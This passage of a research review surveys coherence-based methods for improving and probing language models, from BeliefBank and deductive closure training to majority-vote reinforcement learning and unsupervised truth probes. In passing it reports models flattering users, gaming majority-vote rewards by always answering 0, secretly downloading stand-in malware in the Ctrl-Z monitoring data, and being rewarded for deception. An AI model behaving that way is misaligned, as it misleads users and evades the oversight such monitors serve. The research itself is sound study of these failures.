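The option with the smallest penalty is to reject "a pine is a vertebrate". These numbers are invented, but the real solver made the same correction. The solver could also introduce errors. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules treated these facts as signs of a cat. Together, the rules outweighed the model's answer, so the solver concluded that a rat is a cat.

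Overall, the solver raised consistency, the share of applicable rules that the answers obey, from 72.5% to 96.0%. The F1 score rose from 69.3% to 85.8%. This score combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true statements it accepts.

However, the rules gave the solver information about the world that the model may have lacked. Kassner and colleagues drew them from existing databases and checked many by hand. They also used the rules to derive more of the benchmark's correct answers from the ones they had labelled themselves, which favours any system that obeys those rules. The model's errors were also unusually easy to repair. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom, and rules about what an animal cannot be are well suited to correcting such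 errors.

In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) replaced the prepared rules with a second model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Their system, ConCoRD, scores a set of chosen answers by multiplying their odds together. For each relation the answers violate, it also multiplies the score by one minus the second model's confidence in that relation.

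Suppose a model names Tbilisi as the capital of Afghanistan with probability 0.6 and Kabul with 0.4. For Georgia, it gives Tbilisi 0.9 and Kutaisi 0.1. A second model is 90% confident that Tbilisi can't be the capital of both. ConCoRD multiplies the odds of the two answers, and multiplies by 0.1 if they contradict each other. Keeping Tbilisi for both countries scores 1.5 × 9 × 0.1 = 1.35, while switching Afghanistan's capital to Kabul scores 0.67 × 9 = 6, so ConCoRD makes the correction. But if the model had been 90% confident in Tbilisi for Afghanistan and only 60% for Georgia, ConCoRD would have kept the wrong answer and replaced the right one.

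On the questions about animals and plants, ConCoRD raised F1 from 83.1% to 91.4% and consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. When Mitchell and colleagues used the benchmark's own rules instead, the answers were more consistent (93.4%) but less accurate (an F1 of 86.2%). With a larger version of the question-answering model, the benchmark's rules led to slightly lower scores than ConCoRD on both measures. The researchers used some questions with known answers to decide how much to trust each model.

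In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) had the model supply the rules as well. Their system, REFLEX, asks the model why each possible answer might be true, checks whether the model accepts those reasons, and then asks for the reasons behind them. This produces more than 350 statements per question on average. A solver then makes the statements as consistent as it can.

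| System and test | Source of the rules | Consistency | Accuracy or F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | Prepared in advance | 72.5% → 96.0% | 69.3% → 85.8% |
| ConCoRD | A second model | 83.5% → 92.0% | 83.1% → 91.4% |
| REFLEX, EntailmentBank | The model itself | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| REFLEX, OBQA | The model itself | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| REFLEX, QuaRTz | The model itself | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

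REFLEX made the answers much more consistent but hardly changed their accuracy. The tests differ in too many ways to show that the source of the rules was responsible, but REFLEX did have less outside information. One question was which kind of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model assigned high confidence to the claims that river deltas are reservoirs and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. To make the model's beliefs consistent, the solver changed a correct answer about deltas to a wrong one. False beliefs that the solver failed to correct contributed to about 30% of the 50 wrong answers the researchers examined.

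### Deductive closure training

A solver has to repair the model's answers every time someone asks a question. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek et al., 2024) instead uses the repaired answers as training data. In the unsupervised version, the model writes some *seed* claims, writes statements that each seed implies or contradicts, and estimates the probability that each statement is true. A program then chooses labels for the whole group, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the result.

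The program picks the most probable labels that fit together:

$$T^* = \arg\max_T \; c(T) \prod_j p(t_j \mid r_j).$$

$p(t_j \mid r_j)$ is the probability the model gives to label $t_j$ for statement $r_j$. The factor $c(T)$ is 1 if the labels are consistent with every implication and contradiction, and 0 otherwise.

For example, a model might give a probability of 0.6 to the seed "country music originated in the United Kingdom", 0.3 to an implied statement, "the UK is famous for country music", and 0.8 to a contradictory one, "country music originated in the United States". If the seed is true, the implied statement must be true and the contradictory one false, so the product is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the seed is false, the other two can each take whichever label is more likely, so the product is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. The program therefore rejects the seed, even though the model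 gave it a probability above 0.5.

These rules can reverse the model's judgment that a seed is true, but not its judgment that a seed is false, because a false seed places no restriction on the other statements.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B on CREAK, a dataset of true and false claims about people, places and things. They also used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland".

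| Method | Accuracy, main test | Accuracy, paired claims | Pairs with both called true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 71.7% | 63.2% | 34.4% |
| Training on likely seeds only | 80.0% | 72.2% | 20.4% |
| Full method without the consistency step | 77.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Full method | 83.5% | 73.0% | 19.2% |

The consistency step added 6 points on the main test, which is the best evidence here that logic helped. But training on likely seeds alone, without the logical step, produced most of the improvement on the paired claims, and its accuracy on the main test was not significantly lower than the full method's.

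The fall in contradictions is also less impressive than it looks, because after training the model more often called both claims in a pair false. It did this in about 18% of pairs before training and about 28% with the full method. We can work out these figures from the model's accuracy and the share of pairs it labels entirely correctly, because exactly one label is right whenever both claims get the same label. Calling both claims about Zendaya false isn't a contradiction, since she could have grown up somewhere else, but one of the labels is still wrong. In total, the model gave both claims the same label in 53% of pairs before training and 47% afterwards.

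Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simple version of their method improves the model's answer to a question if two conditions hold. The model's answers to related questions must be right with probability at least $p^*$, and seeing a correct related answer must, on average, multiply the chance of a correct answer by at least $1/p^*$. For example, if related answers are right 80% of the time, seeing a correct one must raise a 50% chance to at least 62.5%. They leave the consistency step out of the proof, so it explains why training on related text can help but not why making that text consistent would.

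The method also spreads falsehoods. In another experiment, the researchers told the program to treat deliberately false statements as true, to test whether a model can take in new information. They scored the model on questions whose answers would follow if the statements were true. When they taught it ten such statements, the model scored 0.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 41.7% with one version of deductive closure training. The method is useful for updating a model with real news, but it makes the model's answers fit the new statement whether or not that statement is true. Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could use it to produce consistent misinformation.

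Later work has built the rules into the training objective. The *LoCo-LMs* from *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) improved on ConCoRD in factuality and consistency, especially on unseen facts. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training a model against an arbitraging trader, similar to the one Paleka and colleagues used to measure inconsistency. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, such a trader could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by changing the format of a question or negating a claim.

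The same paper proves that predicting text perfectly can make a model incoherent. Suppose a corpus contains text by authors who contradict one another but have recognisable styles. The best predictor will assign different probabilities to the same claim depending on whose style the prompt resembles, and making the model larger does not fix this. A trader could push the model towards one set of probabilities, but we could not tell from its profits which author was right.

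### The same answer in every wording

Consistency training can also teach a model to give the same answer when a question is worded differently. Many chat models are prone to *sycophancy*, which means shifting their answers towards what the user seems to believe. For example, adding "I think the answer is B" to a maths problem may change a model's answer, even though it doesn't change the correct one.

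Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, train models to ignore biasing cues. They record the model's response to a neutral prompt, add a biasing cue to the prompt, and fine-tune the model to give its original response anyway. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Training against one kind of bias also reduced biased reasoning on eight others. It also reduced biased reasoning that was coherent, which a reader would find hard to spot.

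This method always keeps the model's answer to the neutral wording, whereas a solver weighs the two conflicting answers. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly when they are worded neutrally. Its score falls to 50 when users suggest wrong answers and rises to 85 when they suggest right ones. The table shows what would happen if training made the model ignore users' suggestions completely.

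| Prompt | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70 | 70 |
| User suggests a wrong answer | 50 | 70 |
| User suggests the right answer | 85 | 70 |

The training removes the errors caused by wrong suggestions, but not the 30 errors the model makes with neutral wording. If the model repeats a popular myth in every wording, the training doesn't correct it because the answers already match. Training can also make a model less accurate if the cue contains real information. In this example, accuracy improves only if the users' suggestions are right less than about 57% of the time. Someone therefore has to decide which changes to a prompt are irrelevant.

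The method also needs a prompt without the bias. Chua and colleagues point out that such a prompt is sometimes impossible to write. For example, a model may favour the first option in a list, but one option always has to come first.

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared this method with one that works on activations in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). Output-level training teaches the model to produce the same text for a neutral prompt $x$ and an altered prompt $x'$. Activation-level training instead brings the model's internal activations $a$ for the two prompts closer together. In its simplest form, the loss is

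$$\lVert a(x') - a(x) \rVert^2.$$

Output-level training gave a stronger defence against *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. Activation-level training did less well than the researchers had expected, but it had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. Both methods use the model's own current responses or activations as targets, so developers don't have to write example answers or rely on old ones. But neither method can correct a mistake in the target. If the activations for the neutral prompt reflect a misconception, activation-level training copies it to the activations for the altered prompt.

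*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) proves, however, that under certain assumptions, making outputs more consistent across harmless changes to the input steadily reduces the expected error. The paper measures error with a family of formulas that includes squared error.

The simplest case resembles the earlier result about a claim and its negation. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in one wording and 0.5 in another, and training moves both to their average, 0.7. The average squared error falls from 0.13 to 0.09 if the true answer is "yes", and from 0.53 to 0.49 if it is "no". The improvement is 0.04 either way, but if the answer is "no", the model now gives the wrong answer a probability above 0.5 in both wordings instead of one. If training instead moved both probabilities to 0.9, the error when the answer is "no" would rise to 0.81.

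Consistency training can make sycophancy worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found that methods that reliably reduced *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) consistently increased sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is a stable behaviour, while reward hacking varies more. When a smaller and a larger Llama model labelled the same prompts, their labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Comparing two models gives only indirect evidence of how stable either behaviour is within one model.

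If the explanation is right, it also accounts for the apparent conflict with the DeepMind results. A method that compares answers with and without the user's opinion can detect when the opinion changes the answer. But if a model flatters the user in every version of a prompt, a method that keeps the most consistent answers will keep the flattery.

### Rewarding the majority answer

The remaining approach compares a model's repeated answers to the same question, worded the same way. Wang and colleagues introduced *self-consistency*, which samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. It became popular for maths problems, where different correct methods lead to the same answer and mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

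*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, turns this vote into a training signal. The model answers each question many times. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *TTRL* trained the model on each benchmark's questions without the correct answers, then evaluated it on the same benchmark.

A majority vote can be wrong by chance or because the model prefers a wrong answer. On a yes-no question, suppose each sample is independently right 60% of the time. A majority of 11 samples is then right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 25% and 2%. More samples reduce the effect of chance, but they make the vote less accurate when the model prefers a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote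 Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the reliability of a vote as a guide to how easily the chosen label could change with a different set of samples.

Training on the vote compounds the effect. Consider two questions with three possible answers each. On the first, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each wrong answer 30% of the time. On the second, it gives the right answer 35% of the time, one wrong answer 45% of the time and the other 20% of the time. Suppose we take enough samples that the most likely answer always wins the vote, and that each round of training doubles that answer's odds.

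| Rounds of training | First question: right answer | Second question: right answer | Second question: popular wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 45% |
| 1 | 57% | 24% | 62% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% | 87% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% | 96% |

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training with this kind of reward makes the probability of the model's most likely answer approach 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

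Average accuracy can still rise a lot. If 60% of the questions are like the first one and 40% are like the second, accuracy rises from 38% to about 58% over the five rounds, approaching the 60% of questions on which the majority was right from the beginning. But the model also becomes almost certain of its wrong answers to the other 40%. Before training, a user could have seen from the varied samples that the model was unsure about these questions, but after training nearly all the samples agree.

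How much a model can gain in this way depends on how often its majority answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, cites a study in which the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of questions from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and about 73% of questions from the harder AIME 2024 exam.

Most rewards can be correct even when most majority labels are wrong. In another study that the review cites, only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority is wrong, wrong answers that don't match it still correctly receive 0. If the model answered every question the same number of times, these figures imply that only about 13% of the rewards were wrong on questions with a wrong majority. But every reward of 1 on those questions went to a wrong answer.

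What the model learns from one question also affects its answers to others, so its final accuracy can be higher or lower than in the simple example. Useful lessons from several questions may reinforce one another while unrelated errors cancel out. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors within a batch of questions have a shared component, in order to determine when rewards based on the majority answer can replace rewards based on the correct answer. According to the paper, it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

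### When the model learns to agree with itself

A model can also earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used majority rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on science problems. By step 846, the model was giving 0 as its final answer to unrelated problems. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. This earned the full reward because all the samples agreed. The model could still solve the problem, but training had taught it to ignore the result when giving its final answer.

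This kind of collapse can lower accuracy further than strengthening popular errors does. In the two-question example, accuracy could never fall much below the share of questions with a correct majority, but a habit that earns reward on every question can reduce accuracy to almost nothing. *Checking the Checkers* describes one study in which the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its reward rose. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps.

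*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) traces how this happens during training on a set of maths problems. Performance on test questions outside the training set improved and then deteriorated. The decline coincided with a sudden jump in the model's reward and in a measure of how far its outputs had moved from the original model's. Developers can detect both jumps without knowing any correct answers, and could stop training when they appear.

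Errors that grow gradually may not give such a clear warning. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compares majority rewards with rewards based on correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. With majority rewards, agreement between samples rose much faster and soon reached its upper limit. Accuracy then levelled off at around step 125. Training did not collapse, but once the samples all agreed, the majority vote provided no new information.

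Several researchers have tried to make training on self-generated rewards more stable. According to the review *Checking the Checkers*, methods that use no outside information delay collapse but can't correct a consensus that is systematically wrong. The review cites a study using a full-size training dataset, in which every reward based only on the model's own outputs eventually led to collapse. Even in the most stable settings, this happened by roughly 1,000 steps.

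One possible improvement is to use the full distribution of sampled answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority vote reduces dozens of answers to one label, so a 45% to 35% win counts the same as a near-unanimous vote. Keeping the distribution preserves the evidence for the second answer, but it can't show that the second answer is correct.

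Outside checks can catch popular wrong answers, at least for some problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a tool that checks the model's answers before the vote counts them. A checking tool doesn't have to be very reliable to help. In one study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool accepted were correct, but giving those answers extra weight in the vote still beat ordinary majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made the results worse.

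Providing correct answers to only some of the problems can also help if developers choose those problems well. In another study from the same review, providing answers to 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose at random.

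## Do the methods still work on the hard questions they are meant for?

Researchers have mostly tested coherence methods on school maths, film reviews and common misconceptions, because the answers are already known. These benchmarks also make the task easier, because truth is usually the most prominent difference between items, true and false items are about equally common, and every item has a right answer. Canavan and colleagues argue that real questions will often lack these properties, so the usual tests make the methods look better than they are.

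For example, a company might want to find malicious commands among the commands its AI agents run. Nearly all would be harmless, and a model might represent their length or style more strongly than whether they are safe. Someone studying a proposed tax might ask a model which claims about it are correct, but some would depend on values, or on facts the model doesn't have. Canavan and colleagues built datasets with each of these problems and tested existing methods on them.

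### The methods they compared

They assumed that a developer has a language model, hard questions without labels, and much easier questions with labels. *Easy-to-hard generalization* means training on the easy questions in the hope that the skill carries over to the hard ones. Every method had to score how likely each statement was to be true, without letting the model reason in writing first. A *few-shot* prompt includes some labelled examples.

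| Method | How it scores a statement | Labels it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Asks the model directly | None |
| Random few-shot prompt | Adds examples with random labels | None |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompt | Adds examples labelled by the model in earlier rounds | None |
| Random probe | Uses a random direction in the activations | None |
| CCS | Uses the direction with the lowest CCS loss | None |
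| Principal component probe | Uses the direction in which contrast pairs differ most | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Uses a direction learned from number comparisons | Easy questions |
| Supervised probe and golden few-shot prompt | Learn from correct answers, as an upper limit | Hard questions |

Most of the tests used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The researchers used the 70-billion-parameter version for questions without an answer, and both versions for malicious commands.

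The unsupervised probes often failed, even though Canavan and colleagues gave them help that a real user couldn't get. The researchers chose the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary maths problems, and they used the correct answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

### When something stands out more than truth

The first dataset came from GSM8K. Each prompt showed a maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and claimed that the first solution was more correct than the second. The researchers then made one solution, chosen at random, stand out. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had also reached that solution's answer. In the others, the solution had extra punctuation, such as exclamation marks, or described the working in the past or future tense.

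The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by no more than 5 points, and a change of tense by no more than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion was the most salient of these features, which made the methods more likely to find it instead of truth.

This distraction is more realistic than the random words that Farquhar and colleagues added to film reviews, but the failure is also easier to excuse. Professors are usually right about school maths, so an unsure reader would reasonably give the professor's opinion some weight. The opinion misled the methods only because the researchers had chosen it at random, which no one could tell from a single prompt.

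Two other tests used features that were already in the data. LIAR is a set of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated, so tracking one doesn't help with the other. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method tracked political leaning, as it should. But with a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better than accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many principal component probes.

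The other dataset, Civil Comments, contains comments from news sites. The researchers asked whether each comment was sexually explicit. For every method except bootstrapped prompting, the answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better.

The LIAR result suggests that harder questions could make salience a bigger problem. A small model can often identify which side a politician is on even when it can't determine whether a statistic the politician quotes is right. On questions a model is less able to answer, truth is likely to be less prominent in its activations, while political leaning may be just as prominent.

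### When nearly every item has the same answer

Subtracting the "Yes" and "No" averages, as CCS does, can remove information about truth when most of the correct answers are the same. Canavan and colleagues tested this by varying the share of correct solutions in a GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%. They measured how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in a separate test set.

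CCS and the principal component probe did much worse than with a balanced set when every training solution was correct, as expected, but about as well or better when every solution was wrong. The second result surprised the researchers, because subtracting the averages should remove information about truth in both cases.

One possible explanation is that some wrong solutions look more wrong than others. Suppose the gap between the "Yes" and "No" activations is −5 for a solution with an obvious error, −1 for one with a subtle error, and 5 for a correct solution. If the training set contains equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors, the average gap is −3. Subtracting this average gives the obvious errors a score of −2 and the subtle ones a score of 2, so a probe can still find the direction that separates them. Correct solutions in the test set lie further along the same direction, with a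 score of 8. If the gap were 5 for every correct solution, a training set of only correct solutions would contain no such variation.

The same example shows how a good ranking can hide wrong labels. The probe's score for a statement is

$$s_i = \theta^\top\left[(\phi_i^+ - \mu^+) - (\phi_i^- - \mu^-)\right],$$

where $\phi_i^+$ and $\phi_i^-$ are the activations for the two texts and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the averages. These scores always add up to zero over the training set. Unless they are all exactly zero, some are positive, so a user who treats positive scores as "true" will accept some of the training solutions even if every one is wrong. AUROC doesn't detect this mistake, because it measures only the ranking.

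Detecting malicious commands was a harder test. The dataset, Ctrl-Z, contains sequences of ten commands written mostly by GPT-4o mini while it worked on computer tasks. In the malicious sequences, the model secretly tried to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. The researchers trained each method on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe.

When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the easy-to-hard probe on the larger Llama reached an AUROC of 0.87, and no other method exceeded 0.75. This probe was trained only on number comparisons, so the mix of safe and malicious commands couldn't affect it. On the smaller Llama it reached 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 on that model with a balanced training set.

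Even an AUROC of 0.87 may not be enough when attacks are rare. If 9,900 of 10,000 sequences are safe, a malicious sequence would, on average, look less suspicious than about 1,290 of the safe ones, so someone checking the most suspicious sequences first could have to read many harmless ones before finding it.

The unsupervised methods did poorly on Ctrl-Z even with balanced training sets. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post about the work, attributes this to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so a probe that sorted them by length would do little better than chance. A method could also get some rankings right without judging safety, by recognising the style of a weaker model that wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones.

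### Questions without an answer

The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what the law or the government should do. Canavan and colleagues treat these claims as having no objectively correct answer. They wanted methods to give correct maths solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political claims scores in between.

To measure this, they calculated how much of the variation in scores comes from differences among the maths solutions. Let $G$ be the scores for maths and $P$ the scores for politics, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$. In an equal mixture of the two, the *relative confidence* on maths is

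$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}.$$

The table uses invented scores to show how it works. In each case, half the items get one score and half get the other.

| Pattern | Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident about maths, unsure about politics | −4 and 4 | −1 and 1 | 94% |
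| Equally confident about both | −4 and 4 | −4 and 4 | 50% |
| Sorts the items by subject | 2 and 4 | −4 and −2 | 5% |

The measure doesn't show whether the maths scores are right, so the researchers also report AUROC on maths. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the average scores for maths and politics are equal, 60% means the maths scores are spread only about 1.2 times as widely as the political ones, while a spread twice as wide would give 80%.

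The methods failed in different ways. CCS separated maths from politics, much as it had separated "Banana" from "Shed" in the film reviews. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well but ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

Coherence doesn't discourage such answers, because liberal positions tend to fit together and be easy to predict from one another, and so do conservative ones. The confidence term in the CCS loss also penalises uncertainty. A model can err in the opposite direction by refusing to commit to either a claim or its negation, which lets it avoid contradictions. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) calls this "vacuous coherence", and also describes models that commit and are coherent but overconfident.

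The supervised probe did well on this test, but the researchers had trained it to give political claims a middling score. It could do that by recognising the subject, without detecting whether a question had an answer. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing two such different subjects is unrealistic. A better test would mix answerable and unanswerable questions about the same subject.

### Easy labels and combined probes

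Canavan and colleagues also tried to repair the methods. One idea was to train a single probe with the CCS loss on hard questions and correct labels on easy ones. The hard questions should lead the probe to features that matter for the task, and the easy labels should exclude features unrelated to truth. For example, a probe that detected only a professor's opinion could not tell whether 51 is larger than 72.

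The easy labels provide information about the world, which coherence lacks. They also show which end of the scale means "true", at least on the easy questions. But they can't rule out that the method has found a feature that matches truth on easy questions and differs from it on hard ones.

The other idea was to combine many probes, in case one of them tracked truth. The researchers built each *ensemble* from 128 or 256 probes, using either random probes or the leading principal components. They tried two ways of weighting the probes. The first, *consensus weighting*, adds the probes one at a time and reverses any that mostly disagree with the ensemble so far. This uses no outside information, so if many of the probes track political leaning, combining them may only strengthen that signal.

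The alternative gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy questions. If probe $k$ has an AUROC of $A_k$ on them, its weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{(A_k - 0.5)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(A_j - 0.5)/0.1}}.$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one with 0.5. But in an ensemble of one such probe and 127 that are no better than guessing on the easy questions, the good probe gets only about 30% of the weight.

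On LIAR, only the ensembles of principal components avoided following political leaning, and they didn't solve the same problem on Civil Comments. Neither the ensembles nor the probe trained on both kinds of question worked reliably across the tests. The researchers also tried rescaling the probes so that each had the same spread of scores, but this made performance worse on maths problems that included a professor's opinion.

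*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, that probes can generalise reasonably well from limited supervision. Canavan and colleagues cite it as evidence that probes trained on simple statements can work on harder multiple-choice questions. But those questions still had known answers, and the results on Ctrl-Z suggest that success may depend heavily on the model.

### Removing distractions by grouping the pairs

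Researchers can remove that distraction by subtracting separate averages for the "Banana" and "Shed" reviews, but only if they already know about the added words. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) propose a way to find such groups without knowing about the words.

Cluster-Norm first averages the two sets of activations in each contrast pair. Suppose one activation is 3 in both halves of a "Banana" pair and −3 in both halves of a "Shed" pair, and another is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. The first averages to 3 or −3, but the second averages to 0 in every pair. Grouping pairs with similar averages can therefore separate them by the added word but not by which text is true. Cluster-Norm then subtracts the "positive" and "negative" averages separately within each group, adjusts for differences in spread, and fits a probe in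 the usual way.

Laurito and colleagues tested it on Mistral-7B, fitting each kind of probe 50 times. The table gives average accuracy.

| Test | Probe trained with labels | CCS | CCS with Cluster-Norm | Principal component | Principal component with Cluster-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with random words added | 94% | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% |
| Film reviews with Alice's opinion added | 85% | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% |
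| Common misconceptions, default prompt | 81% | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| Common misconceptions, professor prompt | 81% | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% |

Cluster-Norm removed much of the distraction caused by the added words, and also helped on five other models. It made no real difference to the tests on misconceptions, where the prompts contained no distracting feature for it to remove. Accuracy on those tests still depended on whether the prompt introduced a careful professor. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

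They also found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had. Only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B learned Alice's opinion, although more did on other models. In one of the earlier experiments, on identifying the topic of a text, CCS stayed accurate on all three models they tried, even without Cluster-Norm.

Besides coherence, Cluster-Norm assumes that a distracting feature is the same in both halves of a pair, which isn't always true. In the COPA item where a man cuts in line, one possible ending is pleasant and the other unpleasant. A feature like pleasantness could cancel out in the averages just as truth does, so the grouping wouldn't detect it. Grouping may also make imbalance worse, because almost all the statements in one group might be true even if the whole dataset is balanced.

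When Canavan and colleagues applied Cluster-Norm to the maths problems with a professor's opinion, accuracy hardly improved. The professor gives a different number for each problem, so these pairs may not form clear groups the way reviews ending in one of two words do. Maths solutions and political claims might be easier to group, but the researchers didn't run Cluster-Norm on all their datasets.

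### Accuracy, uniformity and use

A feature may need to do more than satisfy coherence rules before we treat it as what a model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, which a feature can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the feature gives the right answers to questions that the model should be able to answer.
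- **Coherence:** it obeys the rules of logic and probability, stays the same when a sentence is reworded, and works on combinations of sentences.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to decide what to output.

Measuring accuracy requires questions with settled answers. On such questions, being true usually goes together with other properties, such as being easy to verify online, so a probe trained on them may learn to detect one of those properties instead of truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein studied probes that other researchers had trained with correct labels. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their accuracy fell to 40–60% when the test included sentences with "not".

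Uniformity matters most for questions nobody can answer. If one feature tracks truth for cities, numbers and plants, it might also do so for a disputed scientific claim. The easy-to-hard probe relies on this uniformity, and its results on Ctrl-Z suggest that the larger Llama has a more uniform feature than the smaller one. Herrmann and Levinstein describe weak evidence against uniformity. In one experiment, the direction of truth seemed to differ between sentences about cities that contained "not" and those that didn't.

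Such a failure may come from how the probe was trained rather than from the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies a model that was rewarded during training for deception in some contexts. A probe fitted in the wrong context can fail on this model even though the activations still contain the truth. A probe fitted to a mixture of contexts read the truth perfectly at the final layer. Fitting this probe required correct labels and enough variety in the contexts to separate the truth from the answer the model was supposed to give.

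Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature and checking whether the output changes. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy day. If researchers shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it recommends a newspaper instead, the model was probably using that feature. Coherence and accuracy don't provide this causal evidence.

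A model's use of a feature isn't enough to show that the feature represents truth. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies the four standards to emotions in language models, describes research in which altering emotion representations changed how often models attempted blackmail or flattered users. Those representations affect behaviour, but they don't correspond to accuracy. A representation of the professor's opinion could also pass the test, since a model may well use it to choose an answer.

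Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that we can find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, are more optimistic. They infer a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and check whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They find that this approach usefully describes highly capable models, and that the predictions generally improve as models become more capable. Successful prediction doesn't show that a belief is true, however, because a false belief can predict a model's behaviour just as well.

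The standards work best in combination. On LIAR, a feature that tracks political leaning might pass tests of coherence and use, but comparing it with the accuracy labels would show that it doesn't track truth. Nobody has such labels for questions like whether string theory is right, which is Herrmann and Levinstein's example of a claim that can't be part of an accuracy test. On those questions, we have to assume that a feature that was accurate elsewhere still tracks truth.

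### Failures that nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues had labels for the test questions, so they could see that their methods had failed. A developer using the same methods on unanswerable questions would see little sign of a problem. A probe that had found political leaning could still have a low CCS loss and give confident scores. Bootstrapped labels that marked every liberal claim as correct would still be consistent. Success on GSM8K might also reassure the developer, even though it is weak evidence of how well the method works on political questions.

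Canavan and colleagues give the example of a company that uses a method to look for AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method missed these cases, the company would have no record of them to use in correcting it, and the failure might stay hidden until it caused serious harm. The researchers therefore recommend testing new methods on datasets that share the difficulties of their intended use, though they warn that real tasks may have other difficulties nobody has thought of.

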